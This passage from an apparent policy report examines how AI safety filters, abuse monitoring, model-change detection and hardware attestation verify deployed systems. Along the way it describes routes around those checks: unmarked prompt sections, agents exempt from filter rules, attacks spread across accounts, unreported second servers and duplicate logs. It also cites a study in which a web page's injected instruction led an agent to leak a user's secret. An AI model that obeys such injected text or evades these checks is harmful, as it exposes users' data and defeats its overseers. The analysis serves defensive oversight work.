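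Lapses also tend to occur together. In 2023, the share of companies that met a given requirement ranged from 47.6% to 90.5% across the 12 requirements. If lapses were independent, about 1% of companies would have met all 12 (the product of the 12 shares). In fact 14.3% did, so some companies are careful about everything and others neglect several requirements at once. An inspector with little time could therefore check one or two requirements at many companies and return to those that fail.

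Verizon investigated data breaches from 2016 to 2018 and found that no company was fully compliant at the time of its breach, even though some had a signed certificate. This is suggestive, but investigators have good reason to keep looking after a breach until they find a fault, and many companies without a breach were not fully compliant either.

Customers made these changes or let them happen, mostly without intending to cheat. The comparison works well for AI that customers run themselves. It is too pessimistic for hosted AI, because the supplier can read a customer's filter settings at any time, while the card companies depend on what an assessor finds on a visit.

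### Medical software with approved future changes

Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again each time.

In a plan for AI software, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans and wants to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan would specify which images the company may use for training, which separate images it will use for testing, and how many strokes the new version must detect. If the new version detects fewer, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the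 software to detect tumours too, it needs a new application.

This resembles the EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes, but the FDA reads the plan and can reject it, while a European vendor of recruitment software approves its own plan. The FDA may also require the plan to include performance standards and a duty to notify people if the device does not work as intended.

After approval, the FDA relies on inspections of the manufacturer's records, reports of injuries and malfunctions, and recalls. Recalls give only limited evidence about planned changes because they depend on someone noticing a problem. Software that slowly becomes worse at detecting strokes in one group of patients may never produce an obvious malfunction, and a doctor who misses a stroke may blame a poor scan. A recall also may not reveal whether the fault was in the original software or came with an update, unless the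 manufacturer discloses which version each hospital was using and when. Even a manufacturer that follows its plan perfectly has to test the software only when changing it, so it may miss a drop in performance after a hospital buys a different scanner.

For general AI assistants, the FDA's approach best fits the supplier's own updates. In the hospital example, the supplier could have had a plan for replacing the underlying model on day 90, with a minimum score on questions about maximum doses. The plan would not cover the administrator switching off a filter on day 40 or the engineers retraining the local copy on day 120. It would also be harder to write than a plan for stroke software, which only has to detect whether a scan shows a stroke. The supplier of an assistant would have to decide in advance which of thousands of possible questions the new model must refuse.

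## What can a supplier detect when it hosts the model?

Every request to a hosted assistant passes through the host's servers, where the supplier or cloud company can check it before the model answers. The supplier therefore doesn't have to wait for an update or a yearly inspection to check the system again. In the formula for regular checks, the interval $T$ falls from months to the time between two requests, which averages under two seconds for a service that handles 50,000 requests a day. If the host refuses every request that fails the check, no user receives an answer from the altered configuration.

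A supplier that hosts the model can check only the parts of the safety configuration it can see, which usually don't include the customer's human approval steps.

### Requests that arrive without a filter

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers models from several suppliers through its Bedrock service. Customers can build filters there for harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data. But according to Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, whoever sends a request can bypass a filter unless the customer's access rules require it.

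AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) explains how such a rule works. The customer's administrator names a filter in the permissions of the people and programs that use the models. AWS compares the filter attached to each request with the one named in the permissions. If they don't match, AWS rejects the request with an "access denied" error before it reaches the model.

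How much this guarantees depends on how the administrator writes the rule. One of AWS's sample rules accepts only version 1 of a filter, while others accept any version or an unnumbered draft. Numbered versions can't be edited, so under the version 1 rule, a hospital administrator who wanted to drop the overdose filter on day 40 would have to create a new version, and requests that used it would fail until someone also changed the permissions. A rule that accepts any version would let those requests through, because the filter would still have the same name.

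AWS lists some gaps in the rule. A user can mark which parts of a prompt the filter should read and leave a harmful passage unmarked, although the filter still reads the model's whole response. The rule also breaks services that call the model several times for a user, including AWS's own agents, because some of those calls carry no filter. AWS recommends separate permissions for these services, so a customer's agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, may run outside the rule.

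A newer feature attaches the filter automatically, regardless of what the programmer wrote. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a company's central administrators can apply one filter to every Bedrock request from all of the company's accounts. If a department adds its own filter, both apply, and the stricter setting wins. The administrators can also have AWS ignore the marks that exempt parts of a prompt from the filter. AWS recommends this to prevent users from bypassing the filter, but the sample policy below its instructions has the opposite setting, so an administrator who copied it would leave the exemptions in place.

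A checker would also need to read further options in the released version. AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, says that administrators can exempt particular models. It also warns that an incorrect filter identifier can leave the safeguards unenforced and make the models unavailable.

AWS operates this mechanism, but the customer decides what it enforces. If the hospital's central security team sets the rule, a pharmacy administrator can no longer switch off the overdose filter on their own, though the central team still can. A regulator relying on the rule would therefore need to know who can edit it, and would want to hear about any edits. AWS can log changes to filters, as well as complete requests and responses with a trace of what the filter blocked. However, the customer has to turn on request logging,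 and those logs go into the customer's own storage.

The rule can also be missing. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers an automated control that fails any access policy without the filter condition. A customer that runs it regularly would find out if someone had deleted the condition, which none of the per-request checks would reveal.

### Permission to weaken filters, and monitoring for misuse

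As the first section described, any customer on Microsoft's cloud can loosen the filters' thresholds, but turning a harm filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Microsoft accepts requests only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, so many small companies cannot apply. Because of this approval process, Microsoft knows which customers are running without a filter. An inspector who visits a customer's own machines rarely starts with that information.

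A customer with approved settings can still misuse the system, so Microsoft also analyses prompts and responses for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its terms. Authorised Microsoft employees may then read the flagged material and confirm or correct the software's classification. They need a manager's temporary permission and must use a secured workstation. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

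A calculation with invented numbers shows why software alone would struggle to identify abusive requests. If one request in 100,000 is abusive, a million requests include ten abusive ones. Software that flags 90% of abusive requests and 1% of harmless ones would flag nine of those ten, along with about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. If the host suspended customers after a single flag, it would nearly always suspend someone whose request was harmless.

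Looking at a whole account makes abuse much easier to detect. An account that sends 200 harmless requests gets two flags on average, while one that mixes 20 abusive requests with 180 harmless ones gets about 20. Fewer than one in 10,000 harmless accounts of that size would reach ten flags if false alarms were independent, but they aren't. A pharmacist who asks about overdoses all day might collect as many flags as an attacker, and telling the two apart may require a human reviewer.

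Customers who handle confidential records have good reason to object to strangers reading them, and Microsoft lets such customers apply for modified monitoring. If it approves them, humans no longer review their data, and Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate as a result. It still notifies these customers of possible abuse and tells them to be ready to respond to avoid a service interruption. A customer could also apply to switch off filters, and if Microsoft approved both requests, it would have less information about a customer that also had fewer safeguards. Microsoft applies stricter criteria for turning off monitoring on some of its advanced models.

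OpenAI faces the same conflict between privacy and detection. Under its Zero Data Retention arrangement, it does not keep an eligible customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems compatible with this arrangement evaluate each interaction separately, although some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions. In the invented example, such a system would process each flag separately and could not add them up.

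In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions without breaking the promise to customers. If it works, much of the conflict would disappear. Outsiders can't judge whether it works until they see how the system combines information from several requests and how it handles false alarms.

A careful attacker can spread requests over many accounts so that no account collects enough flags to stand out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern AI models while they are running, lists this as a threat from users. Checking customers' identities before giving them access makes this tactic harder, because the attacker needs a plausible identity for each account.

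### Vetted customers

OpenAI checks customers more thoroughly before giving them access to models for advanced cybersecurity work. A security company may need a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to show a client that its systems are vulnerable, while a criminal may need the same exploit to break in. Their requests can be identical, so a filter based on the text can't block one without blocking the other.

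Legitimate security testing differs from an attack in whether the target's owner gave permission. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak, one of its access programmes for security work, define abuse to include activities carried out with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation granted. A host can verify who the customer is and ask what work it does, but it usually can't see the contract between a security company and its client.

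OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes more than one level of access. The ordinary level for approved defenders covers the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. A specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for authorised work that needs offensive techniques, such as developing exploits or taking malware apart. OpenAI says that even approved customers will still have some requests refused.

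This kind of check mainly verifies the customer, whereas the EU's conformity assessment verifies the system. A customer could pass the vetting and then give its agent access to far more networks than the work requires, and the original approval would still be accurate. The approval can also become outdated without any technical change, for instance if a security company hires someone dishonest or an attacker steals an employee's password.

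The conditions that apply after approval address part of this problem. A Daybreak customer must use the organisation, workspace and project named in its approval, and may use the access only for internal security work. It may not pass the access on to its own customers or build it into a product. OpenAI can easily enforce the restriction to a named project, because requests reach its servers through a project. Resale is harder to detect, because a customer could forward other people's requests through the approved project. OpenAI would then have to notice that the work looked like that of several companies.

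Neither programme grants Zero Data Retention by default, so OpenAI can look for patterns across the requests of the customers it has given the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft, by contrast, lets the same customer request exemptions for both weaker filters and less monitoring.

### A defence contract that keeps the model in the cloud

OpenAI cited hosting as an argument for its agreement with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) in February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three uses that OpenAI wants to rule out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions about people. The agreement covers deployment in classified environments, where outsiders will rarely find a breach.

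OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices, which are computers in the field such as those on board a vehicle or weapon. It runs the safeguards itself, keeps full discretion over them, and can update its classifiers, the programs that sort requests and responses into permitted and forbidden. OpenAI engineers with security clearance help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. According to OpenAI, this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the three lines. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

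Hosting the model gives OpenAI a real advantage over handing over a copy with a list of forbidden uses. A customer with its own copy could retrain the model or delete the filters, as the hospital's engineers could on day 120, and OpenAI would have only the contract to rely on. With hosted access, the department cannot alter the weights or OpenAI's filters on its own. OpenAI can also add a classifier for a new kind of misuse without waiting for the next version of the model.

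The classifiers may be unable to verify all three prohibitions. The contract prohibits the system from being "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons, but a request to summarise a thousand messages may not show who wrote them or why an official wants the summary. The limit on weapons applies where law or policy requires human control, but any thought an officer gives to a recommendation before acting on it happens away from OpenAI's servers. The cleared staff may have more information than the classifiers, but OpenAI does not specify how much of the work the staff see.

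OpenAI also argues that a cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model on board. This is plausible for a drone that must keep working when it loses its connection, but weaker for a system that stays connected, which could in principle send images to a distant server and receive instructions. OpenAI depends on its other safeguards in that case.

This is also one party's description of a contract, first published the day after the two sides agreed. Three days after the agreement, OpenAI announced extra wording that mentions surveillance using commercially acquired personal data. It also said the department had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, which suggests that the first version left doubt about an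 important use.

### What the host does not see or does not act on

A host doesn't know what safeguards the customer's own software has unless the customer reports them. For example, AWS lets customers run its filters on text from models that operate elsewhere, such as on a hospital's own machines. The hospital's software then has to send each text to AWS for checking. If a programmer deletes that step, AWS receives nothing and can't tell whether the check was removed or there was no text to check. When the model runs on Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service, AWS handles both the request for an answer and the check, so it can refuse requests that skip the check.

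Hosting does help when a customer retrains a model through the supplier's service. Ansari points out that retraining removes safeguards inside the model, such as its refusals, while controls outside it can stay in place. The hospital's retraining would do less damage on the supplier's servers because a separate filter would still screen the answers.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's classification already rely on technology that a major provider uses commercially. But he finds that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capabilities. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one point on the other two.

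A host may also overlook a problem that it could have tested for, because monitoring finds the kinds of harm it is set up to look for. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that the European Commission then opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrections. The reports and the regulators made the problem public, although xAI hosted the model and could examine its output at any time.

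A host that finds a breach has to decide whether to act against a paying customer. If it suspends the account, it loses the customer's fees immediately, while the harm it prevents might have fallen on someone else. This probably makes a host more reluctant to suspend a large customer than an anonymous user who pays by credit card. Customers with a Microsoft account team can apply for exemptions, and they are presumably among those Microsoft would least like to lose. Terminating a defence contract would be harder still, and OpenAI writes that it does not expect to have to.

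Smaller penalties are easier to use. A host can refuse one request, tighten a filter or suspend one project without stopping the rest of the customer's work. A warning would be enough for most of the careless changes in the hospital example, where nobody intended to break a rule. An outside authority that received figures on warnings and suspensions could check whether a host treats its largest customers like everyone else.

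### Changes that the host makes itself

All of these mechanisms let a host watch its customers, but they give customers little protection against the host, which can change the weights, core instructions or filters without changing the model's name. Suppliers announce some updates in advance, but customers have to look for the others from outside the system.

Ristea and Mavroudis define the problem precisely. Let $i$ be the name by which people reach a model, and let $c$ be a context, which includes the time, the country and the user's account. The configuration that answers is then $r(i;c)$. The name is stable over a set of contexts $C$ if

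$$r(i;c) = r(i;c') \quad \text{for all } c, c' \in C$$

They call a safety claim "bound" if the system's name refers to one known configuration in every context where people intend to use the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound". Suppose an auditor tests the hospital's assistant in Brussels in March, and the hospital relies on the result at all its sites for a year. The claim is bound only if the same configuration answers at every site throughout that year. A gradual rollout can make it unbound, because two pharmacists may get different versions on the same afternoon.

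A safety check on a model may no longer apply when the host changes. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, with filters that Microsoft operates. A hospital that tests a model through OpenAI and then uses it through Microsoft has no direct evidence about the Microsoft version, even if both versions have the same name.

OpenAI's own identifier does not solve the problem, as the first section described. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a change in the identifier as a sign that the underlying system has changed, but this would work badly as an alarm. In Ristea and Mavroudis's experiment, no identifier accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any model name, so two responses chosen at random from the same name would have different identifiers, and raise an alarm, more than four times out of five.

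The identifiers are nonetheless tied to dated versions. The general name "gpt-4o" shared 121 identifiers with the August 2024 version, 94% of all those seen for that version, and none with the May or November 2024 versions. This fits OpenAI's documentation, according to which the general name pointed to the August version at the time. An outsider could therefore have used the identifiers to tell which dated version was answering, but not whether that version had changed since the audit. OpenAI has since deprecated the identifier field, and its newer programming interface does not include it.

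### Testing for a change from outside

A customer who can't rely on labels can test the model on two dates and compare the distributions of its answers, meaning how often each kind of answer appears. Comparing single answers doesn't work, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't changed.

One general way to detect a change in a model is to send it the same prompts many times in March and again in May, then calculate a number $D$ for how far apart the two sets of answers are. The tester then pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates $D$, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the model has not changed, the real split into March and May should look like any of the random ones. If the real $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that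 something changed. An unchanged model will produce a false alarm 5% of the time.

The number of requests depends on how small a change the tester wants to find. Suppose that the tester simply counts refusals, and that the model's refusal rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of requests needed on each date is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

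| Refusal rate falls from 98% to | Requests needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 135 |
| 95% | about 585 |
| 97% | about 3,820 |

A tester therefore needs few requests to detect a large loss of safeguards but many to detect a small one. Frequent testing adds to the total. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about one every three years, but detecting a fall from 98% to 95% would then take about 1,270 requests on each date. Sending hundreds of dangerous questions every day may also look like an attack to the host's monitoring, so a tester would be wise to arrange the tests with the host beforehand.

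Researchers have found more efficient ways to answer the related question of which model a service is running under a given name. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy using eight carefully chosen queries. Other tests compare a service's answers with a reference sample from the genuine model, and one is designed to work even when a host tries to evade it. But Ristea and Mavroudis also cite Cai and colleagues (2025), who conclude that tests based on software alone don't reliably detect subtle substitutions.

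These tools test for a different model, so one that correctly recognises GPT-4o every time may never show a customer that the supplier has loosened a filter. Large services run on varying hardware and software, which can slightly change a model's answers, and a tool sensitive enough to pick up every such difference will report changes that have nothing to do with safety. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that existing methods were not designed to tolerate as much variation as they observed. For a safety check, simply counting refusals may be better, because it measures the behaviour that the finding is about.

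A host that knows the test questions could adjust the new version until it passes. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the questions into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the test, and a private set that the tester changes over time. If the private questions reveal a change and the public ones don't, the host may have adapted to the test. The tester would also have to send the private questions from varied accounts and locations so that they blend in with ordinary traffic.

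Even then, the outside test gives only a probability and can't prove that the configuration is the one that passed the check. To prove that, Ristea and Mavroudis use signed statements from the host's hardware, which require the host's cooperation. A hospital can start the outside test without asking anyone, if somebody saved the model's answers on day 0.

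## Can a customer's own machine prove that the safeguards are still running?

When the assistant runs on the hospital's own machines, the supplier has to rely on reports from software that the hospital controls. Those reports are no more trustworthy than the warning light in a reprogrammed diesel truck.

With remote attestation, a machine's hardware produces and signs the report, so administrators can't simply rewrite it. The report is good evidence of what the machine loaded, weaker evidence of what it did afterwards, and no evidence about other machines.

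### How the hardware measures and signs

The hardware is often a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine. Even an administrator with full rights over the operating system can't normally read or alter what runs inside it. The steps below combine the procedure described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) with the fresh challenge used in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023).

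1. The hospital starts the assistant inside the TEE. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, the measurement $m$.
2. A verifier, such as a server at the supplier, sends a new random challenge $n$.
3. The hardware signs both with a key $K$ that the hospital cannot extract. The software can add further data $d$, for instance a hash of an answer it has just given.
4. The verifier checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker or cloud company, confirms that $n$ is the number it just sent, and compares $m$ with an approved value.
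5. If everything matches, the verifier releases something the hospital needs, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights, or accepts the answer as genuine.

The signed statement is therefore

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{K}(m, n, d)$$

The signature shows that the statement came from a genuine TEE, and the challenge shows that it isn't a recording. But the comparison in step 4 is only as reliable as the approved value. If the software is public, the verifier can build it and compute $m$ independently. If the supplier keeps its filter secret, a regulator who sees a matching hash still has to trust the supplier, or an auditor, about what the program does.

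It also matters who sets the approved values. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024) describes Keylime, an open-source attestation tool in which a system administrator enters "golden values" for known good states. This works well for a company protecting its own servers from intruders. But an administrator at the hospital who controlled the golden values could switch off the filter on day 40 and approve the result.

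### Which of the hospital's changes would show

Suppose all three changes in the hospital example affect the local copy. The program that runs a model is usually separate from the weights and settings, so the hashes taken at startup reveal a change only if they cover the part that changed.

| Change | Shows if the hardware measures only the program? | Shows if the program also checks settings and model files at start-up? |
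|---|---|---|
| An engineer deletes the filter from the program's code | Yes, at the next start | Yes, at the next start |
| The administrator switches off the filter in a settings file (day 40) | No | Yes, at the next start |
| The hospital installs the supplier's new model (day 90) | No | Yes, although the change is legitimate |
| Engineers retrain the local copy (day 120) | No | Yes, at the next start |
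| A pharmacist starts approving recommendations unread | No | No |

If the system hashed everything, including the drug database, adding a drug would produce a value that nobody had approved yet. Designers therefore leave out the parts they expect to change often, and the hospital can alter these without affecting the measurement.

### Tying a test result to one model

A hash of the weights can link a model to its safety tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when the supplier and the auditor don't trust each other. The supplier doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the supplier could train the model on them.

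Both sides encrypt their material and send it to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE runs the test and releases only an overall score. It also signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes it in a log.

When someone starts the model in a TEE under this system, the TEE hashes the weights, compares them with the published statement and aborts if they differ. The hospital's retrained copy from day 120 would therefore not start, nor would a wrong version installed by mistake. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the request, the model and the test score, which in Ristea and Mavroudis's terms binds the safety claim to a known model. But a model with a poor score also gets a valid statement, so somebody still has to set a pass mark.

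Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The AWS TEEs they used could not run the model on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs large models.

| Set-up | Tokens (pieces of words) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
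|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor without TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, an answer of 200 tokens would take nearly two minutes in the TEE and one second on the graphics processor. By the prices in the table, the TEE version cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version with suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not build one.

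They also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics processor, but the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The rates of toxic output were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

A TEE can certify that a supplier made a compressed model from a particular original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the compressed model could then serve as an approximate audit of the original. Only further tests can show whether the two models refuse the same requests, because the certificate covers only the compressed model's origin.

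### Showing that a filter ran

A test result tied to the model's weights doesn't show whether an administrator has switched off a separate filter. Jin and colleagues designed a system for this problem that lets the operator of an AI agent show users that a particular filter processed a particular response, without revealing how the rest of the agent works.

The operator puts the filter and its settings inside a public program, which the hardware measures when it starts. That program then loads the private agent, including its fixed instructions, and passes everything the agent receives or produces through the filter. For each request $x$ and response $r$, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with

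$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$$

A user who has the public program can check that the measurement belongs to it and that nobody altered the response afterwards.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on an AWS TEE. They edited a line of the filter's code in ten trials, changed a byte of the signed statement in a hundred, and altered the response in another hundred. Verification caught every change. These trials show that the implementation works as designed, but a determined attacker would be a much harder test.

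Running in the TEE made filtering and answering 25–38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the roughly 1 cent for a machine that could run the agent without a TEE. The difference would be negligible for a hospital but could matter to someone running a free service.

The filter performed much worse than the proof. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety model, to classify examples from a public collection of toxic conversations. It flagged only 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. An operator could therefore present a valid proof for a dangerous answer that the filter had missed. A dishonest operator could also study the public filter to find ways past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as a proof of safety.

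Their experiment has another gap, because the agent's model and the filter's model both ran on outside services. The TEE measured the program that sent text to those services, but a user couldn't tell from the measurement which weights the services ran. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the services. A hospital could avoid the problem by running the filter model inside its own TEE, but it would need a more powerful TEE.

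The measurement also excludes the agent's fixed instructions, because the operator wants to keep them secret. The public program could sign a hash of the instructions without revealing their text. An inspector could then see whether the instructions had changed since day 0, but not how.

*KNOX* (2026) extends the idea to actions. Its hardware-backed records let a verifier confirm which weights produced an output and that a tool ran only after the action passed every applicable safeguard. This would be useful if the hospital let its assistant order drugs as well as answer questions. The records would show that an order passed the permission check, but not whether the permissions were sensible.

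### Checking the model files before they load

The tests in *Attestable Audits* ran slowly mostly because they used ordinary processors. Some newer graphics processors have a protected mode that a TEE can include. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) used one to run Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model four times the size of the one in *Attestable Audits*, without compressing it.

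The system was designed to let users see what information an AI service passes on about them, but it also contains the check that the hospital example needs. The hardware measures a software package that includes the expected hashes of the model files. A start-up program hashes the separately downloaded weights and configuration, and loads the model only if these hashes match the expected ones.

The hardware can therefore attest to roughly 64 gigabytes of weights by measuring a much smaller package. If the hospital's engineers replaced the weights on day 120, the start-up program would not load them. If they also replaced the expected hashes, the package's measurement would change and the verifier would reject it.

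The paper reports that recording each piece of user information before it left the TEE added only 0.44% to the running time, based on 723 tasks that an agent completed with other software. Both versions in the comparison ran inside a TEE, so this figure excludes the time added by the TEE itself. It also excludes the check of the model files, so it is not the overhead of attestation.

The records could help with the conflict between privacy and monitoring. Before the system can send anything derived from a user's data outside the TEE, it has to log the content, the recipient and the reason. In the experiment, all 13,402 requests to outside tools matched a log entry. A hospital could therefore let the supplier receive reports of safety incidents and check afterwards exactly which information the supplier got.

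The same paper demonstrates that approved software can still do harm. A user gave the agent an invented secret, asked it not to share the secret with outside services, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent followed it without telling the user. Attestation could not have revealed a problem, because the system was running the approved software. The user could find the leak only by reading the log.

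### What commercial services offer

Ansari rates attested inference, in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) certifies which model produced an answer, as "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs another two to three years of integration. According to Ansari, as of 22 May 2026, Google and AWS rented out TEEs, and Nvidia sold graphics processors with a protected mode. But neither these companies nor Anthropic or OpenAI let customers request attested answers through their ordinary model services. He attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not missing technology.

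He puts certificates that tie each output to its input, weights and TEE in a longer-term category, roughly five to ten years away. This may be too cautious, since prototypes such as *Attestable Audits* already sign each response, though on a small scale. He gives the same rating to zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove mathematically which model produced an output without relying on trusted hardware. Producing them for the leading models takes far too long for commercial use.

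Anthropic and Google already use a simpler kind of signature. They sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their servers can recognise it when a customer sends it back. An outsider can't use these signatures to confirm which weights produced the final answer. *Attestable Audits* describes test results tied to a particular model, but customers can't yet get these from suppliers because the suppliers' evaluation reports are unsigned.

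The survey leaves out Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which Ansari treats as a repackaging of OpenAI's own. Shiina and colleagues mention a Microsoft service, announced in 2024, that runs models in TEEs, and similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Attested answers may be somewhat closer to being available than Ansari's table suggests. However, such services mainly protect customers' data from the host. A supplier that wants evidence from a customer's machine has to assemble a system from available parts.

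Ansari's comparison of adversaries still gives a good reason to try attestation. No matter how a customer retrains a model, the altered weights won't match the approved hash. He rates attestation as adequate against a moderately capable person who retrains the model, but only partly effective against one with few resources. The weaker opponent should be easier to stop, so the individual ratings deserve less confidence than the argument about hashes.

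### Between one start and the next

The hospital might not restart its assistant for months, which leaves the gap between time of check and time of use open for just as long. Some systems therefore keep measuring after start-up. On Linux, a widely used operating system, the Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash each program file when the machine runs it. In simplified form, a security chip combines every new hash with the previous result:

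$$h_i = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{Hash}(\text{file}_i))$$

Software can add to this chain but can't remove an entry without restarting the machine. The machine sends the verifier its list of files and the latest signed value of $h$. The verifier recalculates the chain from the list, and the result won't match $h$ if someone has deleted an entry.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which researchers ran an unapproved script on a server monitored by Keylime. Keylime could detect such a violation in under a second, and after about three seconds the other servers had cut off their encrypted connections to the machine. In the earlier formula for regular checks, this would reduce both the interval between checks and the repair time to seconds.

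But the system recorded only files that the machine ran or that the main administrator account read. If a program running under another account loaded the filter's threshold from a database, the system would not record a change to the threshold. The review *Remote Attestation* treats checking a program's files and checking its behavior while it runs as separate techniques.

Continuous measurement also produces errors. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail on machines that nobody had tampered with. They also found five weaknesses that could let an attacker escape detection. Automatically updated lists of approved files reduce these problems, but the verifier still has to monitor the machine online all the time. That is difficult at sites with poor connections, which are the reason the invented hospital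 keeps its local copy.

False alarms can outnumber real alterations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a supplier monitors 300 customer machines, and customers alter 2% of them each month, the rate used earlier, which is six machines. If every machine also gets one update a month, and 10% of the updates produce a measurement that isn't on the approved list, there are 30 false alarms. Only one alarm in six would come from a real alteration, and the supplier's staff might stop investigating promptly.

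To avoid this, the supplier has to approve each new value before the update reaches its customers and decide when to withdraw the old one. If the old value stays valid indefinitely, a hospital can keep running a version with a known security flaw. If the supplier withdraws it immediately, every hospital that updates a day late fails the check. A grace period of two weeks might be reasonable for routine updates but too long for a serious flaw.

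Even perfect continuous measurement covers only the machines enrolled in it. The hospital could run the approved assistant on one server, where it would answer every challenge correctly, and run an altered copy on another. The second server would send no reports, and the supplier would have no reason to expect any.

A dishonest operator could run two copies of the approved logging software, record leaks in one and show users the other. Both copies would pass attestation, so Shiina and colleagues' system ties the AI service to one particular log, which has its own cryptographic key, and users check that they are reading that log.

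A supplier can't tie a model to one machine in this way if the customer already has a readable copy of the weights, which anyone can get for an open-weight model.

The customer also has the machine itself, and researchers have shown that people with physical access can defeat the protections of some TEEs.

### What to withhold until the check succeeds

A customer can ignore a failed check, or avoid checks entirely by not answering the challenge. *Remote Attestation* points out that attestation only establishes a device's state, and that someone must then block, update or reset a compromised device. The customer has a much stronger reason to comply if the machine can't do its job until the check succeeds.

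*RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's published attestation architecture, describes how a bank's computer might refuse to do business with a machine that is not known to be in a good state, and how a healthcare system might refuse to send such a machine patient records. The architecture separates the verifier, which assesses the evidence, from the party that relies on the assessment. The supplier could therefore run the verifier while someone else decides what to withhold from the machine.

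For the hospital's local copy, the key to the weights is the most valuable thing to withhold. The supplier could deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to a TEE that runs approved software. Unless someone broke the TEE's protection, the hospital would never have a readable copy, so its engineers couldn't retrain the model on day 120 or run it on an unreported server. Measurement alone can't prevent the use of such a second machine.

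This would make the hospital less independent. It had a good reason to retrain the assistant on its own prescribing guidelines, but it would now need the supplier to approve a retraining program that runs inside the TEE, test the new model and add its hash to the list. If the supplier charged heavily or took months, hospitals would have a reason to choose an open-weight model instead.

The key also protects only against changes made before the supplier releases it. If the administrator later switches off the filter through a setting that the TEE doesn't check, the assistant keeps running. The supplier can reduce this risk by including the filter's settings in the measured software. It can also make the key expire after a day, so that the machine has to pass the check again. Some proposed chips would similarly need renewed permission to keep working.

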